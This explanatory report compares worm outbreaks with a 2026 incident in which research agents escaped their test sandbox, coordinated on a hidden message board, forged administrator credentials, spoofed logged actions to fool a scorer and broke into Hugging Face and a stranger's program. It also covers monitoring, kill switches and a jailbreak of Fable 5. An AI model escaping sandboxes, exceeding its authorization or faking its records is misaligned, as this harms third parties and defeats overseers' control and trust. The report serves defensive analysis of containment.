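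Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. They were lucky that it used a network port that few other important services needed. The blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not respond to such a worm in time and that defences would have to be automatic. They added that a worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have sat unnoticed on tens of thousands of machines, and that defenders might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

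Slammer disrupted cash machines, flights and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre, mostly by overloading networks, even though it contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything. A fast worm built to wipe disks would have wiped them before anyone could stop it.

### How quickly and how widely defenders must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 conference paper, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to study how fast an automatic defence would have to be if people are too slow to respond. They assumed that such a defence existed and varied how quickly it reacted, what it blocked and how much of the internet took part.

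The 2003 paper "Internet Quarantine" modelled its basic case on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. It ran every simulation at least 100 times and planned for the 95th percentile, because a worm that happens to find victims early can spread much faster than average. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80 per cent in 95 of every 100 outbreaks. A defence counted as fully effective if it kept infection to 1 per cent after 24 hours.

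The 2003 paper "Internet Quarantine" compared two ways of blocking a worm. Address blacklisting refuses all traffic from machines identified as infected, so every new infection needs its own entry on the list. Content filtering recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from, so one description covers all copies. In simulations where every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting contained a worm like Code Red only if it reacted within 20 minutes, while filtering could take up to two hours to react.

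The 20 minutes can be worked out by hand. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of them. If an infected machine tries r addresses a second and N machines are vulnerable, it finds a victim on average once every

2³² / (r × N) = 4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds,

which is about 20 minutes. A blacklist that works faster than this cuts off most infected machines before they infect another, and the outbreak dies out. A slower one only delays it. With Slammer's figures of about 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the same formula gives 14 seconds.

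Faster worms also leave much less time for filtering. A worm making 1,000 infection attempts a second among the machines vulnerable to Code Red would leave defenders two minutes to respond. Slammer had fewer victims but made more attempts per second, and it spread nearly as fast. The people who began filtering it within an hour would have needed to act about 30 times faster, and everywhere at once, to contain it.

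The results were worse when only some networks filtered traffic. The simulations used a map of more than 11,000 networks and the real locations of machines that Code Red had infected. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their edge, with a reaction time of two hours, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering at the biggest internet providers worked much better because most traffic passes through them. Filtering at the 40 biggest could hold the same worm below 5 per cent of vulnerable machines.

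Even the 100 biggest providers could not contain a worm that made 100 infection attempts a second. They covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but the worm still reached 18 per cent of vulnerable machines when the defence reacted in less than a second. It made enough attempts to find the few paths that nobody was blocking. Against a fast enough threat, then, a faster response can't make up for gaps in coverage. This matters for AI models whose weights many people hold, since some holders may refuse to help stop a misbehaving model.

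These results come from simulations of the 2001 internet with idealised defences, so the exact percentages should not be applied elsewhere. The ranking of filtering above blacklisting also depends on every copy of the worm having the same code. If the worm changed its code with each infection, one description would no longer match every copy, and in the worst case filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

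### WannaCry and the unregistered web address

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry spread through a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, and it hit hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped it by accident when he registered a web address, as he described the next day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

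The attack had begun at about 8 a.m. UTC. Hutchins came back from lunch at about 1:30 p.m. UTC and obtained a copy of the worm. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address so that he could count infected machines by recording which ones contacted it. He did not know that the worm tried the address before doing anything else and shut itself down if it got an answer. It encrypted files and looked for new victims only if it got none.

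The worm had stopped before anyone knew it. At about 6:23 that evening, Hutchins asked an employee to examine the code, and the employee reported that registering the address had triggered the encryption. For a while, the people who had stopped the attack believed they had made it worse. Another researcher had published the opposite conclusion, and Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted his test files when he blocked his machine from reaching it. Confirming that the registration had stopped the worm took much longer than registering the address.

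The check's purpose is uncertain. Some people took it for a deliberate kill switch, but Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers, whose test systems often answer for every web address, including ones that don't exist. Necurs, another piece of malicious software, checks five random addresses to detect such systems. WannaCry used one fixed address, so when Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it shut down as it would have on a test system.

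Luck was only part of the reason the worm was stopped. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year as part of his job. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that the practice was so common that somebody was bound to register this one. It was lucky that registering it stopped the worm, since most such addresses only let researchers watch. Defenders can prepare to exploit a mistake like this, but they can't count on an attacker making it.

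The stop was also incomplete. Hutchins warned at the time that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Someone had to keep the address online, and on the first day the servers behind it nearly reached their maximum load. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he writes that the kill switch stopped the ransomware but that the worm is still spreading across the internet nine years later. He estimates that the worm reached between 3 and 16 million computers and encrypted perhaps a couple of hundred thousand of them.

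### How well worms predict AI

A frontier model could not spread at anything like the rate of the Slammer worm. Slammer fitted in one packet, whereas a model's weights take far longer to copy and need expensive chips to run. The 138-second figure is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how fast a model would escape.

Large models also run slowly. Hutchins remarks on MalwareTech that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He thinks talk of AI attacks at "machine speed" is mostly marketing, because the fastest attacks have been automatic for decades and few criminals use AI for the rest. He is more concerned with the delay inside the victim's organisation, between the first alert and when somebody cuts the attacker off. In many firms this takes days. According to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took an average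 of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another or to gain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

Hutchins proposes disconnecting a computer automatically when it triggers a serious alert of a type that is rarely false, and investigating afterwards. A firm can always reconnect the computer, but it can't undo the theft or encryption of its data. Knight lacked this control, which doesn't require AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts the remedy but objects that Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's timings while dismissing its figures on AI-enabled attacks, which come from the same data. That is a fair criticism of his case that AI has changed little, but the argument for automatic disconnection holds whether or not AI is behind the faster attacks.

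Worms are a poorer guide to what an agent does when someone blocks it. Slammer sent the same packet everywhere, so one filter caught every copy, and WannaCry kept contacting the same address after Hutchins registered it. An agent can read an error message and try another route. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* is much more worried than Hutchins and argues that agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers. If an agent rewrote its code for each machine, defenders could no longer rely on filtering and would have to use blacklisting, which gives them less time to respond.

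Some evidence supports Hutchins's opposing view. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. But the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and its results were still improving as the testers let it do more work. Newer models have since appeared, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company, Hugging Face. That success rate is better read as a measurement of one model in early 2026 than as a limit on what agents can do.

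However, an agent can adapt only while it has access to a model, whereas a worm carries everything it needs and can keep running for years after its author has lost interest. If the agent loses access to every model, the programs it has left running can't adapt, just as Slammer couldn't.

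## How long it took to notice and stop AI agents in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI began to stop them on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off on its own. As with Knight Capital in 2012, the software doing harm elsewhere was running on the company's own machines, and the company could have halted it at any moment.

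The main source is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute in UTC. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with fewer safeguards than customers get. The timings therefore show how quickly a developer stopped a hosted model in its own research environment, and may not apply to a public service, where OpenAI has more safeguards.

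### Warnings before July

The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. But they could download software from a package server that OpenAI ran for them. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and added their own. At 18:24 on 26 May, agents used the same server to reach the internet.

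An internal team saw the messages and the internet access around that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because agents were probing the research network for open connections. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to leave messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, which delayed the response. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so scanning a network looks like part of the task. But agents had held administrator rights on the server since the evening of 26 June, and responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

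Late on 4 July the package server failed under the agents' traffic. Staff who were restoring it noticed signs of tampering and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, 40 days after agents had first reached the internet. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI's shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the table that gives times to the minute is probably more reliable.

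OpenAI repaired the server but continued to use the research model, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again by a different route. The rebuild had happened to erase the messages on the agents' old message board, but the model had done some of its training while that board existed, and by the afternoon of 8 July its agents had improvised a new one.

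### What Hugging Face stopped by itself

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for the site. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a worker. The agents went from one compromised worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. A responder who saw the first command when it ran would therefore have had until about 05:00 on Sunday to prevent that access.

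Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, Hugging Face told Forlini (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026), but a defender can't know in advance which ones will work.

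Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI control, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90 per cent joined quickly. Ending a single agent's session would have achieved very little, because other agents could still get working credentials and methods from the board.

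Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then closed the two entry routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, 57 hours and 36 minutes after the agent obtained the first secrets.

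Hugging Face does not give the time of its first serious alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of those 57 hours went to noticing the attack and how much to acting on it. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response somewhat.

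Hugging Face also had help from an event that Wijk and colleagues cannot explain. A large number of agent runs ended at about the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped well before the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Some of the decline was therefore not due to Hugging Face's defences, and without it the company would have had a harder time dealing with the agents that day.

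Safeguards on other companies' models then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face tried to use hosted AI models to analyze the attack logs, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also mattered for containment because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest only after decoding the agents' encryption. Replacing only the secrets found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen secrets usable.

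Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents because it didn't know who was running them. In its 16 July disclosure, the company said it could not tell which model was behind the attack. The agents kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's internal network.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool. They also took control of a machine that the package server ran on and created a new administrator account, and at 17:34 an agent solved its exercise.

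OpenAI probably spent some of this time finding out what to stop. The alert was about credentials, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym. Before they knew which agents were responsible, OpenAI's responders could have stopped everything, but they kept investigating instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It wrote again on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also turned up OpenAI's server address, so the companies realised they were studying the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

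Stopping the model altogether took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, including models derived from it. It then found one more checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) that was handling a little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

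| Step | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Decide and begin to act | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the test, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Shut down the model family | 19 July, 17:37 | Staff report it shut down, by 23 July | About 4 days |
| Stop related training and inference | 23 July | 25 July | About 2 days |
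| Confirm | 25 July | Staff find and shut down the last checkpoint, 29 July | About 4 days |

The whole process took roughly 21 and a half days. Noticing took a little over half of that time, deciding and beginning to act took about 1 per cent, and completing and checking the stop took nearly all the rest.

The ten days after 19 July mattered less than their length suggests, because by 20 July OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs and initially denied research agents all outbound network access, so a forgotten checkpoint could do much less than before. Responders had also begun removing what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts that would have remained after the agents were gone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, stayed in use, and Wijk and colleagues used it to analyse the agents' transcripts.

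For Hugging Face, only the time before the break-in counted. The agents regained internet access 76 hours and 32 minutes before they obtained its secrets, so that was the intervention window for preventing the intrusion. OpenAI's time to notice and begin acting was

275 h 57 min + 5 h 34 min = 281 h 31 min,

which is nearly four times the window. A faster decision on 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face at all. OpenAI would have had to notice within about 71 hours, assuming that it then took as long to decide as it really did.

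The result is different if the count starts with the alert of 27 June. Some of OpenAI's staff then knew for 22 days, until the stop on 19 July, that agents were using the package server improperly. By this measure, most of the delay came after OpenAI had noticed the problem, because a warning did not lead to a decision by someone who understood its importance. Stopping one test in June would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from agents that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. A proper investigation in June might have prevented it, since it would probably have found the administrator accounts and the earlier internet access.

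### How the lags compare

The affair included several episodes of misbehaviour, and people recognised some much faster than others. Many of the details became public in OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Willison summarises. In the table, "by 5 August" means that the episode became public on or before that date.

| Episode | Began | Someone recognised it | Time to recognise | Public | Time from start to disclosure |
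|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training reach the internet | 26 May | At about that time, but only one team | Not published | By 5 August | Up to 71 days |
| Agents gain administrator rights on the package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | By 5 August | Up to 40 days |
| Agents take over a program that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service | 9 July | Not published | Not published | 28 July | 19 days |
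| Intrusion at Hugging Face, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July | By 13 July | At most 2.4 days | 16 July | 5 days |
| The same intrusion, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 21 July | 10 days |
| Agents forge administrator credentials on the rebuilt server | 13 July | 19 July or later | At least 6 days | By 5 August | Up to 23 days |

Hugging Face recognised the intrusion about a week before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. Hugging Face had an advantage because its own systems were under attack, whereas to OpenAI the agents looked like one more test. OpenAI told the public within about a day of finding out, so almost all of its ten-day lag came from not knowing. It was also quick to report the first flaw to the package server's maker, on 6 July, the day after it opened the security incident.

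These episodes are a poor sample of how long misbehaving agents go unnoticed, because they all come from one affair and are in the table only because somebody eventually found them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were numerous and noisy, and agents in earlier runs had already drawn attention by crashing a server. An agent that worked alone and slowly, against a victim with no security team, might leave no evidence that could be dated. Typical lags are therefore probably longer than those in the table. OpenAI's investigation gives a small indication of how much people can miss. The earliest file that an agent is known to have written to the package server dates from 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July.

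The timings of OpenAI's response also come from the company's own account. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion, but METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. Even within the investigation's scope, Wijk and colleagues could not be sure they had seen everything. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on having AI agents read them, but they describe those agents as often unreliable. Anyone trying to confirm that a large group of agents has stopped, and to learn what it did, faces the same problem.

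### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI model reads the reasoning another model writes while working, along with the actions it takes. The company had such monitors before July, but they did not run on the evaluations in which the incident happened. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, it also requires them for all other tool use.

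When one of the monitors finds something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Under the 30-minute rule, staff then have half an hour from the page to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the response would take about an hour, plus the Control Room's 35 seconds.

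If staff had taken the full hour the rule allows after the 12:03 alert on 19 July, they would have paused the agents at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that staff would have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a given test, type of agent or type of work at once, so that responders don't have to find each one.

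The 30-minute rule might have done less on 27 June. It applies to unexplained alerts, and responders had a ready but wrong explanation, that the probing came from an authorised hacking test. They could easily have recorded a false alarm and let the probing continue. OpenAI plans to address this with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate whatever the explanation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If such a list had been in force in June, the message board alone would have required escalation.

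OpenAI is also working on a mechanism that ends an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short period. Its stated goal for severe cases is a fully automatic shutdown.

### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If the breach occurred at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived by 04:38 on 10 July. Even if notification and checking took an hour, staff would have had about 23 hours left before the breach.

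The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead, while others declined to take part because they considered it unethical. Even a fairly simple monitor could probably have flagged such statements. There was also other evidence to find, since by the morning of 10 July the agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken over a stranger's program on Modal.

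OpenAI made the claim after the fact, which weakens it. During the investigation, it used what it had just learned to improve its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI does not say how much the monitoring now in use benefits from that work, but a monitor will naturally do well on the case its builders have studied most. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in the same week, so nobody can judge how seriously staff would have taken the page. A fairer test would run the monitor on incidents its builders had not seen and count both the hits and the false alarms.

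The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained spoofed actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors read. These claims can both be true if the monitors read different logs from the ones the researchers received, but neither report shows whether they do. The spoofing the researchers detected was small in scale and meant to fool the test's automatic scorer. It did not alter the agents' written reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would probably still have caught them.

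OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for the July incident, but it is much weaker evidence about the next incident, especially if the next model writes down less of its reasoning. A page is also only a warning, and OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

### False alarms against delay

An automatic shutdown removes the half-hour people take to decide, but it stops harmless work whenever the monitor raises a false alarm. How often that happens depends heavily on how rare real misbehaviour is.

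Suppose that a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and that one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they describe a rather good monitor. On an average day it produces

9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real ones.

Only about 9 per cent of the monitor's alarms are real. If people check every alarm and take the full 30 minutes each time, they spend about five and a half hours a day checking. If the company lets the monitor stop tasks automatically, it saves up to half an hour in each real case but causes about 10.5 needless stops (10 / 0.95) for each real case caught. Leaving aside the staff's time, automatic shutdown is worthwhile if a half-hour delay in a real case does more than 10.5 times as much harm as one needless stop. If dangerous tasks are ten times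 rarer, that threshold rises to about 105 times.

The two sides of that comparison vary a lot. In the July incident, half an hour would have made almost no difference to an intervention window of 76 hours. But at the average pace of 11 July, half an hour was enough for 160 actions inside Hugging Face's systems, and an agent with permission to delete a database can do so in one action. This favours stopping agents automatically when they are about to do something quick and irreversible, and leaving slower cases to people.

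The harm done by a needless stop depends on how the stop works. If the company withholds the model's replies but keeps the agent's files and memory, a false alarm causes little more than a delay, and staff can let the agent continue after checking it. Killing a long training run that hasn't been saved recently loses all the progress since the last save. Stopping a public service also disrupts its customers, so developers are more reluctant to trust an automatic switch there.

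False alarms also do harm when people review the alerts, because reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real one learn to expect the next one to be false too. Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss dangerous agents more often or catch them later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to address this by making a pause the default, so that a tired responder who isn't sure has to stop the agent. Only a record of real alerts could show whether staff follow the rule when the agent is doing expensive research, and OpenAI has not published one.

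## Switching off a model that its developer hosts

OpenAI's responders stopped their agents in July, first by ending the runs of one test and finally, ten days later, by shutting down a checkpoint they had overlooked. OpenAI had full control of its models throughout, but it still had to choose what to stop and then find out whether it had stopped enough. Every company that hosts a model has to make the same choice, because it can intervene at several levels, from blocking a single request to cutting the electricity. A narrower stop disrupts fewer people but leaves more running.

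### From one request to the machines

| What someone stops | Who can do it | What keeps running | How to confirm the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single request | The developer's filter, or the customer who sent it | The agent, which can send another request | Check in the log that the model produced no output |
| An agent's process | Whoever runs the machine it is on, often the customer | Programs the agent has started, and commands it has sent elsewhere | List the programs still running, and look again later for restarts |
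| An agent's credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a cloud company | The agent itself, and sometimes sessions it has already opened | Try the old credentials, and search the logs for later use |
| A customer account | The developer or cloud company that sells the access | The customer's own programs, which can call another model | Check that the account's keys bring in no more requests |
| The model service | The developer, together with each cloud partner | Customers' programs and the developer's other models | Send test requests from outside by every route |
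| The stored weights | The developer, and anyone else who stores a copy | Instances that have already loaded the weights into memory | Search storage and backups, which can't prove that no copy is left |
| The machines | The operator of the data centre | Anything on machines elsewhere | Check that the machines draw no power and send no traffic |

Developers usually stop a single request with a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the exchange and automatically blocks it if it looks harmful. When the classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An agent built on Fable 5 may therefore continue its task on the weaker model after the block.

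An operator can end an agent's process with one command, but the software that manages large services often restarts a program that has stopped, because its designers assumed that a program only stops when it crashes. The operator also has to set that software not to restart the agent.

Cancelling credentials can also take effect late. Many services accept a token (a temporary pass) if it has a valid signature and has not expired, without checking with the issuer each time whether it has been cancelled. A token that lasts 15 minutes can then work for up to 15 minutes after it is cancelled, and one that lasts 24 hours can work for up to a day. Stored permissions similarly cause the 35-second delay in OpenAI's Control Room.

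Deleting a model's weights is a poor emergency measure. An instance that is already running has the weights in its memory and doesn't need the file. Deleting the file also destroys evidence, since investigators may want to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved. A developer who needs to act quickly does better to block all requests to the model first and decide afterwards whether to delete the file.

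### The British advice on pulling the plug

Customers control several of these switches, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, has told them how to prepare. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents, and is working on formal guidance to replace it. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy.

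The NCSC wants such organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The organisation should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt the agent's communications with the infrastructure that runs the model.

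Each of these measures prevents something that the others do not. Cutting the network stops any program the agent left behind from sending out files, and cutting the link to the model keeps a second copy of the agent from planning anything new.

Organisations need to plan ahead to be able to cut one link without shutting down everything else. The NCSC advises them to run the agents, their supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, distinct from any employee's, and credentials that expire quickly. If ten agents share one engineer's account, nobody can cancel one agent's access without locking out the other nine and the engineer.

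An instruction to the agent is a much weaker control than any of these. An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the harness compresses the earlier part and may drop a rule such as "ask before deleting anything". The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

The advice also describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model hosted locally. The strictest level offers the best protection against an agent that tries to reach the outside world. However, it also means that the developer cannot switch the model off itself and can only ask the organisation to do so if a dangerous fault is found later.

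Two of the NCSC's other recommendations are relevant to the attack on Hugging Face. One is to run agents only during office hours at first, when more people are watching. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. The other is to make an agent's traffic easy to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up to find the owner. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it, and such an address might have let it call OpenAI that weekend. But an agent that goes through someone else's hacked machine would show that machine's address instead, and OpenAI's agents did take over other people's systems.

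Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares an agent to a new user "who works nights and weekends and never asks permission", and he wants somebody to be able to stop it without a meeting (Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*).

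### Kill switches for sale

Software companies now sell customers some of these controls. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes several kinds. A session quarantine suspends one thread of work without crashing the agent, so that staff can correct the problem and resume the work. If they can't correct it, a rollback tool may be able to return the affected files or database to an earlier state. A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent that exceeds a limit, such as one on spending.

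Scribner reports that MuleSoft claims a stop order from its Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials, stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but much less plausible for a password the agent has stolen from another company, because MuleSoft would not know the password exists.

The common objection to these products, which Ariel Parnes raised against CrowdStrike's, is that the customer must first know which agent to stop. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest how serious this problem is. According to Scribner, the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of them every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. A kill switch that depended on that monitor's alarm would not have stopped those 20 attacks, however fast it was. Anthropic designed the attacks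 for the test, so the monitor's record on ordinary misbehaviour could well be better.

A circuit breaker partly avoids the objection, because a spending limit can stop a bad agent that nobody has identified. But the limit only catches harm that raises spending, and an agent can copy a password while spending almost nothing.

Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, makes a similar complaint about the AI developers. He told Scientific American that in some of the 2026 incidents agents broke out of a test, while in others someone had connected the test to the internet, by accident or on purpose. In all of them, he said, the agents "weren't being monitored". The developers could have switched the agents off in every case, but did not know that they needed to.

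### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models for all customers worldwide on the day it was ordered to. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Their report reached the government.

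The Commerce Department sent the order on Friday 12 June. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The order used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees.

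The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, even though most American customers could legally have kept their access. The government had asked for a stop at the level of customer accounts, but Anthropic could only stop the whole service. An operator can cut off a particular group of users only if it knows who belongs to the group. A developer would face the same difficulty in cutting off a criminal gang whose members had opened ordinary accounts.

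Anthropic has not published the minute at which the last request went through, but public notices narrow it down. The company's status notice, which said that it had suspended access, carries the time 12:50 a.m. on 13 June in the copy kept by a service that tracks outages (IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The tracker's list of incidents gives the time zone as UTC. The order arrived at 21:21 UTC, so

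00:50 − 21:21 = 3 hours 29 minutes.

If the notice was accurate, Anthropic's own service stopped offering the models within about three and a half hours. It is not publicly known how much of that time was spent reading the letter and deciding how to comply, and how much was spent on the technical work.

Outside evidence came later. At 12:25 a.m. Eastern time, about seven hours after the order, Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown. At 08:25 UTC, about eleven hours after the order, the web-hosting company Netlify announced that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing (Pingoru's *AI Gateway*, 2026). They may have been failing for hours by then. Netlify's announcement is better confirmation than a statement by the company that ordered the stop, because Netlify was trying to use the model and its requests failed.

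Anthropic could not fully withdraw the models on its own, because it also sold them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. According to a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and other models, including Opus 4.8, would keep working (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026)). Amazon complied. If a cloud company had refused or responded slowly, part of the service would have kept running, so a developer that wants a fast stop needs to arrange it with its partners beforehand.

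The models stayed off for well over two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic turned it on first in its own products and promised to restore it on the partner clouds as quickly as possible.

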